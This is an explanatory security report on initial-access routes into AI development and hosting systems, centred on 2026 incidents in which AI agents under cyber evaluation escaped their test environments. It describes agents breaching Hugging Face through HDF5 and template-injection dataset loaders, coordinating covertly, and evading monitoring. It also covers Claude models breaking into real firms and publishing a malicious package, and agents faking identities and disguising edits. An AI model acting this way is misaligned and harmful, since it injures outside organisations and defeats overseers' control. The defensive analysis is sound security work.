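# How attackers first get into AI development and hosting infrastructure

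## Where AI infrastructure runs other people's code

Companies and research groups build and serve AI models on laptops, rented servers, clusters of graphics processors (GPUs) and the software that connects them. Much of the code that runs there comes from outside. Developers install packages and download models and datasets from strangers, and they increasingly let models write and run commands. An execution surface is any place where a system runs code or instructions that an outsider can supply or influence. It usually lies on a trust boundary, the point where data or code passes from a less trusted party to a more trusted one.

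### Initial access and what comes after it

Initial access is the first foothold an intruder gains in a system. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains the usual reference for the term, a catalogue of attackers' goals and methods called ATT&CK. It lists initial access separately from running malicious code, gaining higher permissions (privilege escalation), stealing account names and passwords, moving through the environment (lateral movement) and stealing data (exfiltration). A foothold may be brief. MITRE's *Initial Access* entry gives the example of a password that later changes.

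The step that lets an intruder in is rarely the most damaging one, so the two are easy to confuse. In the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a public hub for AI models and datasets, the attacker got in through a malicious dataset. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) also describes escalation, credential theft and lateral movement, all of which came afterwards.

Attackers can use a credential stolen in one intrusion to start another. The *Incident Report* (2026) from PyPI, the public index where most Python packages live, describes a cycle in which malware in one package steals publishing tokens from developers' machines, and the attackers use those tokens to put malware into further packages.

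### One model, from laptop to gateway

Suppose a small team wants to adapt a freely available language model to answer questions about its company's products. The software in this example is real.

Work starts on a developer's laptop, in a notebook, which is a document that mixes text with code and runs the code piece by piece. The code is mostly the developer's own, so the concern is who else can reach the server behind the notebook. According to Jupyter, the project behind the standard notebook software, anyone who can reach that server can effectively run any code on it. The server therefore requires a secret token by default, but a user can turn this check off. Anyone who passes the check has full access unless somebody has set up finer permissions. Opening a stranger's notebook should not run any code, but if the developer chooses to run the code in it, that code can do whatever the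 developer can.

Code running on most laptops can reach a lot of sensitive data. In March 2026 attackers planted malware in LiteLLM, a popular Python package for working with many AI models. The malware stole keys for logging in to remote machines, cloud credentials, database passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, according to *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, a post on Mozilla.ai's blog. The files it searched included the histories of commands people had typed into terminals and databases, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026). A laptop can also usually connect to the whole internet, the company's source code and its cloud accounts.

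Installing a Python package can run code from that package, and from everything it depends on, with the developer's permissions before the developer has used any of it. A participant in the Python forum thread *Addressing dependency version confusion exploit chain* wrote that pip, Python's standard installer, "by design downloads and runs arbitrary code from the internet". Many packages arrive as source code with instructions for building it, and Cisco Talos, a threat-research group, notes that one common kind of build script runs automatically during installation or even download. Some companies add a package proxy, an internal server that fetches packages for machines that may not contact the internet. The proxy limits where those machines can connect, but a malicious package that passes through it still runs on them.

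The base model also arrives as a file. Pickle, a widely used format for such files, stores a list of instructions that the computer carries out when it loads the file, according to Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* guide. This loading step, called deserialization, turns the stored file back into live program objects, and with pickle it can run the uploader's code.

When the developer saves changes to the team's shared code, a machine called a build runner automatically tests, builds and publishes the software. It runs the team's code and installs the packages again. In an open project, it may also run code that a stranger has proposed. According to GitHub's *Compromised runners*, an intruder who can run commands on such a machine can read secrets from its memory or disk and send them out in ordinary web requests. GitHub withholds secrets from the standard test run on a stranger's proposal,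 but runs started by other events have more permissions. Each job also gets its own token, which covers one repository and expires when the job ends, but a thief can automate the theft and use the token in a fraction of a second.

Runners that a team hosts itself carry more risk. They can usually reach internal networks and may keep credentials from earlier jobs, according to the *GitHub Actions Security Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. AI projects have a reason to run them because much of their code needs GPUs to test. The *Security Policy* of PyTorch, a leading library for training models, calls this hardware "a lucrative target for resource misuse". PyTorch reuses some test machines for unrelated jobs, so code that one job leaves behind could compromise the next. For that reason, its developers build official releases only on fresh machines that they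 discard afterwards.

Some datasets on Hugging Face came with a Python script that had to run before they could load, so a developer who loaded one ran the uploader's code on their own machine. One was GAIA, a well-known test for AI assistants. A user, NelsonGc, complained in *Datasets 4.0.0 RuntimeError* that GAIA stopped loading when version 4.0.0 of Hugging Face's dataset library dropped support for such scripts. Hugging Face also turned off its online viewer for datasets with scripts because "some people were abusing it", according to a reply in the forum thread *Dataset repo requires arbitrary Python code execution*. When a platform processes such a dataset, as the viewer did, the uploader's code runs on the platform's machine, near the platform's credentials and perhaps near the data of other customers who share the platform.

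The team now trains the model on a cluster, a group of machines working as one. Ray, a common framework for distributing this work, runs whatever code it receives and, as Ray's *Security* page puts it, "doesn't differentiate between a tuning experiment, a rootkit install," or anything else. (A rootkit is malware that hides an intruder's presence.) Its developers rely on the surrounding network for protection. Ray does not isolate jobs from one another, and it has had built-in token authentication only since version 2.52.0. PyTorch's features for distributed training accept connections from anywhere without any checks, which its developers chose for speed. Anyone on the same network can therefore run code with the permissions of whoever started the training, which commonly include access to the stored training data and the unfinished model.

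Testing also involves running code from an outside source, in this case the model itself. An evaluation harness is the software that gives a model its test tasks, runs its actions and scores the result. Inspect, a harness from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), sends the model's commands to a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to keep the code inside it from affecting anything outside. As UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes, the harness itself stays outside the sandbox. The tools and scoring code are also outside it, with whatever keys the harness uses to call the model.

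The sandbox is usually a container, an isolated package of software that shares its host's operating-system kernel. A virtual machine, or its slimmed-down form, the microVM, has its own kernel and isolates code more strongly. UK AISI offers virtual machines for high-risk tests. Inspect's automatic setup blocks all egress (outgoing network traffic). But a custom configuration replaces the automatic one entirely, and UK AISI's *Sandboxing* guide warns that the container can then reach the internet unless the new configuration also blocks access. The block never applies to tools that run in the harness's own process.

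Finally, the team puts the model on a hosting server, which stores the model's weights and handles customers' requests. vLLM, a widely used program for this, lets an operator require a key, but the key protects only some of the server's addresses. According to vLLM's *Security* guide, an outsider who can reach the server can use other addresses to run or pause the model without a key. When an installation spans several machines, the traffic between them is also unprotected by default. The developers recommend running vLLM on an isolated network, behind a separate server that lets through only approved requests.

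Several models often sit behind a gateway, a server that holds their keys and passes requests to them. LiteLLM, the package from the laptop, can also run as a gateway. *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*, by the cloud-security company Wiz, notes that one LiteLLM gateway can hold keys for OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft's Azure and Google's Gemini at once, along with permissions in the operator's cloud and connections to the operator's internal services.

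### Why AI work has so many of these places

Like ordinary web companies, AI developers install packages and use build runners, but their work adds other attack surfaces, most of them by design. Notebooks and training clusters, for example, exist to run arbitrary code. Under PyTorch's policy, its developers do not treat the dangers of untrusted models or open training networks as vulnerabilities in PyTorch. On this view, someone who loads a hostile model in the unsafe way has run a hostile program. That position is defensible for a library's developers, but it leaves all the responsibility for safety with users, many of whom think of a model or a dataset as data rather than as something that can run code.

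Agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks on their own, widen the problem because text can now do what only code could do before. An agent reads web pages, documents and messages from outsiders, and may run commands because of what it read. Prompt injection is text planted to make a model follow it as an instruction. An attacker who can get an agent to read such text may not need a software flaw.

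Much of the software is also new. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) describes inference servers, workflow tools and gateways that change quickly and often run outside hardened production environments. Wiz names six AI tools that ship without authentication, including Ollama, a program for running models on one's own hardware, and the notebook tool Marimo. Jupyter requires a token by default, which shows that shipping without authentication is a choice. Missing authentication matters more on servers that hold many keys, such as gateways.

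The forum participant who described pip bluntly also hoped that the easy sharing of code would take priority over security if the two ever conflicted.

### What "most often" can mean

It is hard to tell which of these surfaces most often gives intruders their first foothold, because each kind of evidence measures something different and none covers all attempts.

The ranking of entry routes can depend on whether one counts attempts or successful intrusions. In an invented example, attackers make 10,000 attempts in one year on a group of companies' model servers, and five succeed. They also make 40 attempts through datasets, and eight succeed. A defender who saw only the number of attempts would guard the servers and leave open the route that led to more intrusions.

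Honeypots, decoy systems that researchers put online to record how attackers behave, measure attempted attacks. Enterprise Security Tech's *Attackers Are Quietly Mapping the AI Stack* reports that a decoy Ollama server logged more than 91,000 attack sessions between October 2025 and January 2026. One of the two campaigns behind those sessions was a survey of exposed model servers, which is at most preparation for an attack. A decoy server also cannot record a poisoned package being downloaded to someone's laptop.

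Internet scans count servers that respond, whether or not anyone has attacked them. Counts of installed software are even weaker evidence of intrusions, because the software may not be exposed to the internet. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Wiz found servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect models to outside tools, in at least 80% of cloud environments, but only 5% had one exposed to the internet.

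Trend Micro's *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem* counts 876 CVEs (publicly listed software vulnerabilities) in model-serving and related software, and 114 in the AI supply chain of packages and model registries. The attackers who poisoned LiteLLM published their versions with stolen credentials, which requires no flaw in LiteLLM's code, so the lower count doesn't show that packages are less dangerous. PyPI counted over 119,000 downloads of those versions, though this is not a count of victims, since one automated system may download the same package many times.

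Laboratory tests measure how often an attack works under conditions the researchers chose, not how often attackers try it. Incident reports describe real intrusions, but only those that a victim noticed, traced to an entry point and decided to publish.

Breach surveys pool many such cases and come closest to counting successful entries. The best-known is published by Verizon, the US telecoms company. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that in the 2026 edition, which covers November 2024 to October 2025, exploited vulnerabilities overtook stolen credentials for the first time, with shares of 31% and 13%. *Security Point Break* (2026) notes that part of the fall in credentials came from a change of categories, so even a trend within one survey can partly reflect how breaches are classified. The categories also describe the method of entry but not the system attacked, so a flaw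 in a notebook server and a flaw in an office firewall both count as exploited vulnerabilities.

The choice of cases can reverse a ranking in real data too. Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, based *M-Trends 2026* (2026) on its own investigations in 2025. Exploits were the most common way in, at 32% of the cases where investigators could identify one, and voice phishing, in which attackers deceive staff by telephone, was second at 11%, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. In Mandiant's cloud cases, voice phishing led with 23%, as Fixed Intel reports, and exploits accounted for 6%.

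## Dataset processing: the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

The best-documented case of attackers entering AI infrastructure through data is the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face. AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks got out of the company's test environment. They entered Hugging Face's production systems by uploading datasets designed to misuse the software that opened them.

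Investigators had both the attackers' and the victim's records of this intrusion, which is rare. Hugging Face had its own logs and recovered many of the agents' logs from an outside machine that the agents had taken over. OpenAI wrote a technical report from its records of the agents. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, drew on about 1,300 transcripts that OpenAI shared, but did not check the claims in OpenAI's report. A month later, Swarm traces published *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, by outside researchers who had decoded more than 80,000 pieces of attack code that the agents left in public web links.

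### Why a platform opens strangers' files

People browsing datasets on Hugging Face can see the first rows and search the contents without downloading anything. Uploaders use many file formats, so the platform has to open each dataset and convert it into rows. Background machines called workers do this. A program called the loader reads the files according to a configuration supplied by the uploader, which lists the files and specifies how to read them.

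The loader therefore sits on a trust boundary. According to ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's findings, the workers accepted configurations from users while they held secrets and could access internal networks and cloud credentials. They ran on Kubernetes, the standard software for running containers across many machines. Each machine is called a node, a group of nodes is a cluster, and a pod is the smallest unit that Kubernetes starts, often a single container.

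The agents used file references and templates, which look like plain description rather than code. An uploaded loading script is more obviously a program, and Hugging Face's dataset library no longer supports such scripts.

HDF5, a format for large scientific arrays, lets a file keep its raw data in a second file and record that file's location. This is mostly harmless on a researcher's own computer, but on a platform's worker, the location can be that of one of the worker's private files. The loader opens the private file with the worker's permissions, treats its contents as data and returns them as rows of the dataset. The uploader can then read them without having run any code of their own on the worker.

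A dataset spread over thousands of files may come with an index of where each piece is. The Python library fsspec, which reads many kinds of storage, accepts indexes in which placeholders stand for repeated text, and Jinja2, a common Python template tool, fills them in. Jinja2 also evaluates small expressions, and unless developers restrict it, an expression can reach Python's general functions and run any command. According to ZenML, the agents put such expressions in fields meant for numbers, and the loader evaluated them.

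Hugging Face allowed workers to fetch data only from a list of approved web addresses. The agents first tried to make a worker request credentials from the cloud provider's internal metadata service, which gives machines temporary keys and information about themselves. The list blocked those requests, according to Elastic, a security software company. But it applied only to remote addresses, so it did not check references to local files or templates that ran inside the worker.

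### Two accounts of the way in

Hugging Face described the entry differently in its two publications. Its disclosure of 16 July named "two code-execution paths": a "remote-code dataset loader", which suggests an uploaded script, and a template injection in a dataset's configuration. Hugging Face published a fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. The summary of that account, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, lists the HDF5 file reference instead of the remote-code loader. The HDF5 file reference and the template injection both attacked the same loader, but only the template injection ran code.

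OpenAI's report matches the later version. It describes an agent reading a worker's files through HDF5 on 11 July, and an agent running a command through a template later that day. It also includes a technique missing from Hugging Face's summary, a different misuse of HDF5 that made a worker return a small piece of its memory along with the data.

The simplest explanation is that Hugging Face misclassified the file reference in its first notice, which it published three days after the last recorded action, while it was still investigating. Dubach also attributes the change to new evidence in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. The correction matters for defense. If the agents had used an uploaded script, ending support for scripts would have stopped one of the two techniques. But the loader only had to follow a configuration, so a ban on scripts would have stopped neither.

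### From exposed keys to a worker

The summary of Hugging Face's timeline goes straight from the agents' outside base to the dataset pipeline, but OpenAI adds an earlier step. On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset on Hugging Face. It checked that the accounts could write to the platform and passed the credentials to other agents through an improvised message board.

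These keys let the agents upload under real users' names but gave no access to Hugging Face's internal systems. Anyone with an account can upload a dataset, so the keys mainly saved the agents from having to sign up. That may have mattered, since Swarm traces also describes agents trying to build solvers for CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to block automated sign-ups.

Exposed keys were evidently not hard to find. In May, during unrelated training runs, OpenAI's agents used an exposed Hugging Face token to search for a missing file, then found six more tokens. They created a repository with those and set up a small web proxy on Hugging Face's app-hosting service. OpenAI has no evidence that this activity was connected to the July intrusion. According to Swarm traces, Hugging Face says it revoked the keys that the agents posted publicly during the attack.

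On 11 July, an agent published a dataset whose HDF5 reference pointed at a worker's own files. The worker returned its environment variables (the settings a program receives when it starts), which included credentials for Hugging Face's production systems. The agents also obtained the worker's source code, which probably helped them find the next flaw.

Reading files had already caused serious harm before the intrusion progressed to code execution. Agents in other test runs repeated the technique and shared a production credential from the worker's files. One agent used that credential to obtain a working pair of cloud-storage keys, through steps that included capturing a web page with a public screenshot service and reading the keys from the image. It did not have to run anything on a worker. Elastic sensibly recommends watching for unexpected programs starting on workers, but a defender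 who watches only for those would see nothing unusual when a loader opens a file.

One agent then confirmed that a template could run a command, without running one. Soon afterwards an agent ran a command, in the first known case of OpenAI's agents executing their own commands on Hugging Face's systems.

### From one worker to the clusters

Later on 11 July, an agent used the template flaw to install a remote-control script on the workers. Every five seconds, the script checked a public Hugging Face dataset for new commands, and it uploaded the results there. The agents therefore never had to connect to a worker directly, and the traffic went to an address that a Hugging Face worker would be expected to contact. By OpenAI's count, the agents eventually ran code on 41 production workers.

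The attackers moved from the workers to the underlying machines by using identities they found there. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, they took a node's credentials from the cloud metadata service. The web-address list had blocked them from reaching this service from outside, but code running in a pod could reach it. The credentials let them impersonate the node and request further tokens. They also created a privileged pod with access to its host machine's entire disk, which gave them full control of a node.

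The agents' largest gain in access came that night, through a stolen credential for the connector that Hugging Face used to manage access to its clusters. The credential gave administrator rights on several clusters because somebody had mistakenly assigned its account to a group with unrestricted rights. noze puts this at 22:43 UTC, and OpenAI shortly before midnight. The agents could list about 54 Kubernetes destinations through the connector. Early on 12 July they created a privileged pod in a connected cluster, which showed that they could change Hugging Face's systems as well as view them. According to OpenAI, the agents went from running code in a single worker to having administrative and machine-level access on several clusters in under 13 hours.

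noze concludes that "the chain broke on identities, not on code", and for the later stages that is right. If the connector had held a separate, limited credential for each cluster, the same malicious dataset would have caused a much smaller incident. It does not follow that the dataset flaw was unimportant. Without some way onto a worker, the agents would have had no node credentials to borrow and no connector to misuse.

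Over the next day and a half, the agents used a stolen VPN key to join Hugging Face's internal network, which put 181 devices within reach, and got into the company's source code. Hugging Face's monitoring had produced warnings during the intrusion. An AI system that sorts alerts had connected some of them but did not rate them urgent enough to page anybody, according to ZenML. Once involved, the security team shut down the part of the loader that the agents were abusing and cut off their access to the internal network. The agents' last recovered action was at 14:14 UTC on Monday 13 July.

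### What 17,600 actions means

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, an animated replay of the attack, counts 17,613 actions. The total covers everything that the company could recover from the agents' logs and match to its own. It includes commands on the agents' outside base, a code-testing application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had put online without a login, so it is larger than the number of attacks on Hugging Face. noze gives 3,779 actions for 9 July, two days before the agents first read a worker's files, and 7,677 for 11 July, when they got in and spread.

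ZenML notes that most of the actions led nowhere. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 700 agents took part in the attack, out of roughly 1,200 that used the message board, although Hugging Face's summary refers to "the agent" in the singular. Many agents repeated steps that others had already completed. The total number of actions therefore shows how much effort the agents made, but is a poor guide to how many different weaknesses they tried or found.

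The recovered record also has gaps. The agents compressed and scrambled much of what they sent, and a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that Hugging Face found after working out the key. Hugging Face did the decoding on its own machines with GLM-5.2, a model with freely available weights, because the commercial models it tried first refused to handle real attack code. Swarm traces shared its collection of links with Hugging Face in September. The company recognised the contents as duplicates of material it already had, but it had not known about the list of links, which had stayed online for more than two months.

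### What the agents reached

The agents accessed five datasets and no other customer content, according to the timeline's summary in Schneier's post. The datasets' names and files suggested a link to ExploitGym, the test the agents were taking, or to CyberGym, another test of hacking skill. The agents also read operational records of search queries on the dataset server. Hugging Face found no effect on other customers' models, datasets, apps or packages.

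OpenAI's report gives more detail about what the agents took. They downloaded a 16-megabyte private CyberGym archive, encrypted it, split it into five parts and uploaded these to a public dataset. They took a 731-megabyte private CyberGym file from a user's account with a token they had forged using Hugging Face's signing material. They also read a few rows of protected datasets, which may be among the five datasets mentioned earlier. They downloaded four private code repositories belonging to Hugging Face and collected production credentials, including some for the company's internal messaging. Swarm traces show that they had searched Hugging Face's Slack for information about their test.

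The accounts differ on whether the agents changed any source code. According to noze's summary, Hugging Face confirmed that the agents had write access but found no unauthorised commits, branches or workflow changes. OpenAI says that on 13 July agents modified a private repository, proposed the change and triggered the automated build, and that the proposal was then closed and the branch deleted. Perhaps Hugging Face's review counted only changes that survived. Nothing was merged or released, and the published containers and packages matched their expected digital fingerprints.

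Dubach warns against reading too much into such negative findings. The agents may have been able to tamper with a package even though no tampered package was shipped. Similarly, Hugging Face's network records rule out bulk copying of a database, but smaller files could still have left the network, and OpenAI's report shows that some did.

Hugging Face closed both paths through the loader, which no longer evaluates template expressions in dataset configurations. It also rebuilt the affected clusters, replaced credentials and blocked pods from reaching the metadata service.

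### One intrusion and the question of frequency

The July 2026 intrusion showed that an attacker can get from an ordinary upload to administrator rights, a route that platform owners might previously have regarded as theoretical. The flaws involved were of familiar kinds. Willison (2026), in the blog post *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, relays Hugging Face's view that a human attacker could have found and used the same flaws, only more slowly. Other platforms whose workers open uploads in many formats and hold valuable credentials have reason to look for the same weaknesses in their own loaders.

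Nobody has published how many hostile datasets people upload to Hugging Face or comparable platforms, or how many of them let an intruder in. The forum reply about people abusing the dataset viewer suggests that the July agents were not the first to try this.

The case was also unusual, which makes it a poor sample of how attackers get in. The agents chose Hugging Face because they thought it might hold material about their test. Hugging Face inferred that they wanted the solutions, while Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, think they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Few criminals have either motive. A thief looking for computing power to resell might ignore dataset loaders if an unprotected model server were easier to find. Few intruders also have hundreds of agents to use against one target, running without the safeguards that OpenAI puts on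 its products.

This intrusion is well documented partly because OpenAI, whose model carried it out, contacted Hugging Face. On 16 July Hugging Face did not know whose model had attacked it. The companies made the connection on 20 July, after OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another service, and Hugging Face recognised two that it had already replaced. If a criminal group had been responsible, Hugging Face would have had to reconstruct the attack from its own logs and whatever else it could recover, and might never have learned where the user keys came from. We therefore cannot tell from this case whether intrusions through data are rare or whether victims often fail to trace them back to a dataset.

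The intrusion would also be hard to classify in a breach survey. Elastic lists it under several standard techniques, including exploiting a public-facing application, using valid accounts and compromising the AI supply chain through data. A survey that allows only one method of entry would probably record an exploited vulnerability and count the 41 workers as one breach. The answer would be different for the other organisations that the same agents broke into that week. They got out of the test environment at OpenAI through a flaw in a package proxy, and they reached Modal's customer through an application that anyone on the internet could use.

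## Evaluation environments as the starting point of intrusions

The agents that broke into Hugging Face had escaped from OpenAI's test environment about three days before they first read a worker's files. In the weeks after OpenAI disclosed this, Anthropic and UK AISI found that models had also acted against real organisations during other tests. Whoever runs such a test deliberately gives the model access and permission to run code, so the risk depends on what else the model can reach.

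### How a cyber test runs

An evaluation harness sends the model a task, and the model replies with a command. The harness runs the command in the sandbox and returns the output, and the model replies with its next command. This loop ends when the model submits an answer or uses up its allowance, and the harness then scores the result. The model runs on other machines, but it can reach anything the sandbox can.

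Many cyber tests are capture-the-flag exercises. The testers hide secret text, the flag, on a target machine and tell the model to break in and retrieve it. They usually don't specify a method.

Developers run these tests to find out the most a model could do for an attacker, so they often test their newest models before release. They also switch off classifiers, the filters that block hacking requests in commercial products, because blocking would hide much of what the model can do. They give the models plenty of time as well, and OpenAI let some agents reason far more than its products allow.

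Evaluations also involve many runs. Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers, says in its post *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it runs at least thousands of simulations before a release, typically within 48 to 72 hours. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), cyber tests favour persistence and creativity in getting around obstacles. A model that does well on them is therefore good at finding routes that nobody intended.

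Some of the tasks have no solution. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, the test that led to the Hugging Face intrusion, had not been solved by any OpenAI model. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. An agent that keeps trying to solve an impossible task has good reason to examine its surroundings.

Hacking tests are also hard to monitor. Irregular points out that the logs are full of attacks by design, so ordinary security tools flag most of what the model is supposed to do. The company's own incidents usually began late in a run, often after hundreds of steps.

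### OpenAI's shared package proxy

OpenAI gave each run its own container and controlled the container's network access separately. The containers in the ExploitGym runs had no direct internet connection, but the agents needed to install software. OpenAI therefore let them use a package proxy, a self-hosted copy of JFrog's Artifactory, which had internet access so that it could fetch packages.

This common arrangement is safer than letting every container contact public package indexes, but it meant that all the containers could send requests to one machine with internet access. The agents found several flaws in Artifactory that its maker did not know about. Some let them use the proxy as a relay to other internet addresses, and others gave them administrator rights over it.

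On 9 July one agent took control of the virtual machine running its container and tried to reach the internet from there, but OpenAI's outbound network controls stopped it. The agent then went through the proxy, which was an approved destination. A stronger sandbox would not have blocked this route, because the agents could send requests to the proxy without leaving their containers.

The proxy also supplied software to other machines, so anyone who controlled it could use it to run code on them. Agents stored their own image (the file from which a container starts) in the proxy's cache under the name of a trusted test image. Any machine that then requested the trusted image could have received and run the agents' image instead. OpenAI found no evidence that this happened.

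### Two months of warnings

The first signs came during training, well before the July tests. On 8 May an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive that it could not reach. It tried to reach them through the proxy and failed, but the attempt left a file on the proxy. Four days later another agent, missing a different file, deliberately left a note there asking for it. Other agents found such notes and began to reply. They did not need to exploit a flaw to do this, because OpenAI had given them shared credentials that let anyone who had them write to the proxy.

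By 26 May agents were reaching the internet through the proxy. Around that time an internal team at OpenAI saw forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the next stage of the problem did not know about the board or understand its significance.

On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over the proxy and later installed add-ons that let them run commands on it. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert that something was scanning the research network. Staff traced the scan to the test and worked out that agents were using the proxy as a message board and as a way into the rest of the network. The on-call responders still advised that the run did not have to stop.

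The agents' traffic brought the proxy down late on 4 July. On 5 July, responders to the outage found an administrator account that no employee had created. OpenAI took the proxy offline, rebuilt it, removed the shared credential from new runs and blocked the flaws it knew about. It reported the administrator flaw to JFrog on 6 July and restarted the cyber tests on 7 July.

Just after midnight on 8 July, agents got back on the internet through a flaw that the repairs had not covered. That afternoon they set up a new message board. Some of them had an advantage that OpenAI did not recognise at the time, because their model had been in training while the earlier board and internet access existed. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind that model and found that serious forms of unauthorised communication had risen sharply as training went on. The missed warning in May therefore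 caused more than a few weeks' delay, because the model had also learned from the leak.

OpenAI did not detect the renewed activity until 19 July, when an alert flagged unusual use of identities connected to the proxy. This was 12 days after the restart and six days after the agents' last recovered action at Hugging Face. By then, agents had also gained administrator rights on one of OpenAI's research clusters. On 17 July, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intrusion there had affected OpenAI's data.

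OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, and it used them on many training runs and on most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests. It estimates that the current version of the monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

### An open connection at Irregular

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to start searching its own records on 23 July, and it stopped all its cyber tests the same day. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) covers 141,006 runs in which Anthropic's Claude models could have obtained internet access. In six of these runs, which Anthropic groups into three incidents, Claude broke into the systems of real organisations.

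All six incidents took place in environments built by Irregular. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open, so Claude could reach the internet without escaping the environment. Anthropic attributes the discrepancy to a misunderstanding between the two companies.

Four of the six runs involved Claude Opus 4.7 and the same target. Irregular had invented a company for the exercise without realising that a real website used the same name. When Claude had trouble reaching the simulated company, it found the real website and attacked that instead. It took credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data.

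In another run, an unreleased research model could not reach its target, so it scanned about 9,000 others. It broke into one company's web application using credentials from an exposed diagnostic page and SQL injection, an old technique that inserts database commands into a website's input. It stopped once it concluded that the system was real.

The remaining run shows how far an attack can spread without a chosen victim. In the simulation, Claude Mythos 5 found instructions for a fictional company's developers to install a PyPI package that did not exist. Claude wrote a malicious package and set about publishing it under that name. It needed an email address to open a PyPI account. It first tried to get a phone number for the email account but could not find the money for one, and eventually found an email provider that did not require one.

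PyPI's automated defences removed the package after about an hour. In that time, 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One was a security company's scanner, which installs new packages to check them for malware. Claude's code sent back credentials from the scanner, and Claude used them to get further into the company's systems. Like Hugging Face's dataset workers, the scanner was vulnerable because it routinely opened strangers' files while having access to useful credentials.

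From the victims' side, these incidents look like quite ordinary break-ins through weak passwords, pages without a login, a common web flaw and a malicious package. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed anything, which suggests that published incident reports miss many break-ins of this kind.

While gathering records for an outside review in August, Anthropic found transcripts that its first search had missed. These included a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January 2026. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no other case as serious. The total is now four incidents in seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

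OpenAI's models had used the same open connection. On 4 August OpenAI (2026) disclosed that a model in one of Irregular's tests had attacked a real website whose name matched the fictional target's. Irregular does not name its customers, but CyberScoop used the companies' disclosures to identify the models in its tests as Mythos 5, Claude Opus and GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Irregular, the disclosures that followed Anthropic's all concern the same underlying problem. Counting each announcement as a separate incident would therefore count this one environment several times.

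### Internet access by design

UK AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It had also switched off the developers' classifiers. Between 25 and 28 July, it ran seven models 122 times on two simulated networks. UK AISI's incident report lists 19 actions, across 10 of those runs, that agents took on the live internet outside the bounds of the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

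In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. A human maintainer refused the code. Agents also left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and used. In one of its two actions, GPT-5.6 Sol reused a GitHub token that another developer's agent had left in public view.

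UK AISI's security staff noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and contained the incident within about an hour. The institute had not built any monitoring for the test itself. No agent tried to break out of the virtual machines that separated the test from UK AISI's other systems, but real people were still targets. The sandbox had an open internet connection, so it protected the institute much better than it protected anyone outside.

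The institute found several contributing causes. Some prompts contained errors that made the agent believe it could not solve the task within the rules, although agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed. According to OpenAI, the prompts named some systems as off limits but did not explain how the agents could and could not use the internet. UK AISI had accepted that risk with earlier models and says it did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved.

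### One run in 23,500

Anthropic's July figures work out to one break-in for every 23,501 runs (141,006 runs divided by 6 break-ins). The other published figures show that this could be far from the actual rate at which AI tests turn into intrusions.

| Tests | Internet access | What the count covers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July review | Open by mistake | Runs with a break-in at a real organisation | 6 of 141,006, or 1 in 23,500 |
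| Irregular, advanced simulations | Open by mistake | Incidents, not further defined | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 |
| Wijk and colleagues, on OpenAI's July tests | Through the package proxy | Agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face | About 700 of tens of thousands |
| UK AISI | Open on purpose | Runs with unsanctioned actions, successful or not | 10 of 122, or 1 in 12 |

UK AISI's share is about 1,900 times Anthropic's, but UK AISI counted any action outside the rules, while Anthropic counted only break-ins. The most serious actions in UK AISI's count failed, so its share might well be zero by Anthropic's standard.

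Anthropic's rate also depends heavily on a coincidence, because four of the six runs attacked the company that shared a name with a fictional one. If Irregular had picked another name, and those four runs had stayed inside the simulation, the rate would have been about 1 in 70,500. The September correction adds a seventh run, but it can't be used to update the rate because Anthropic has not published how many comparable runs the first search missed. The total of 481 million is the wrong denominator because it includes training records and tests unrelated to hacking.

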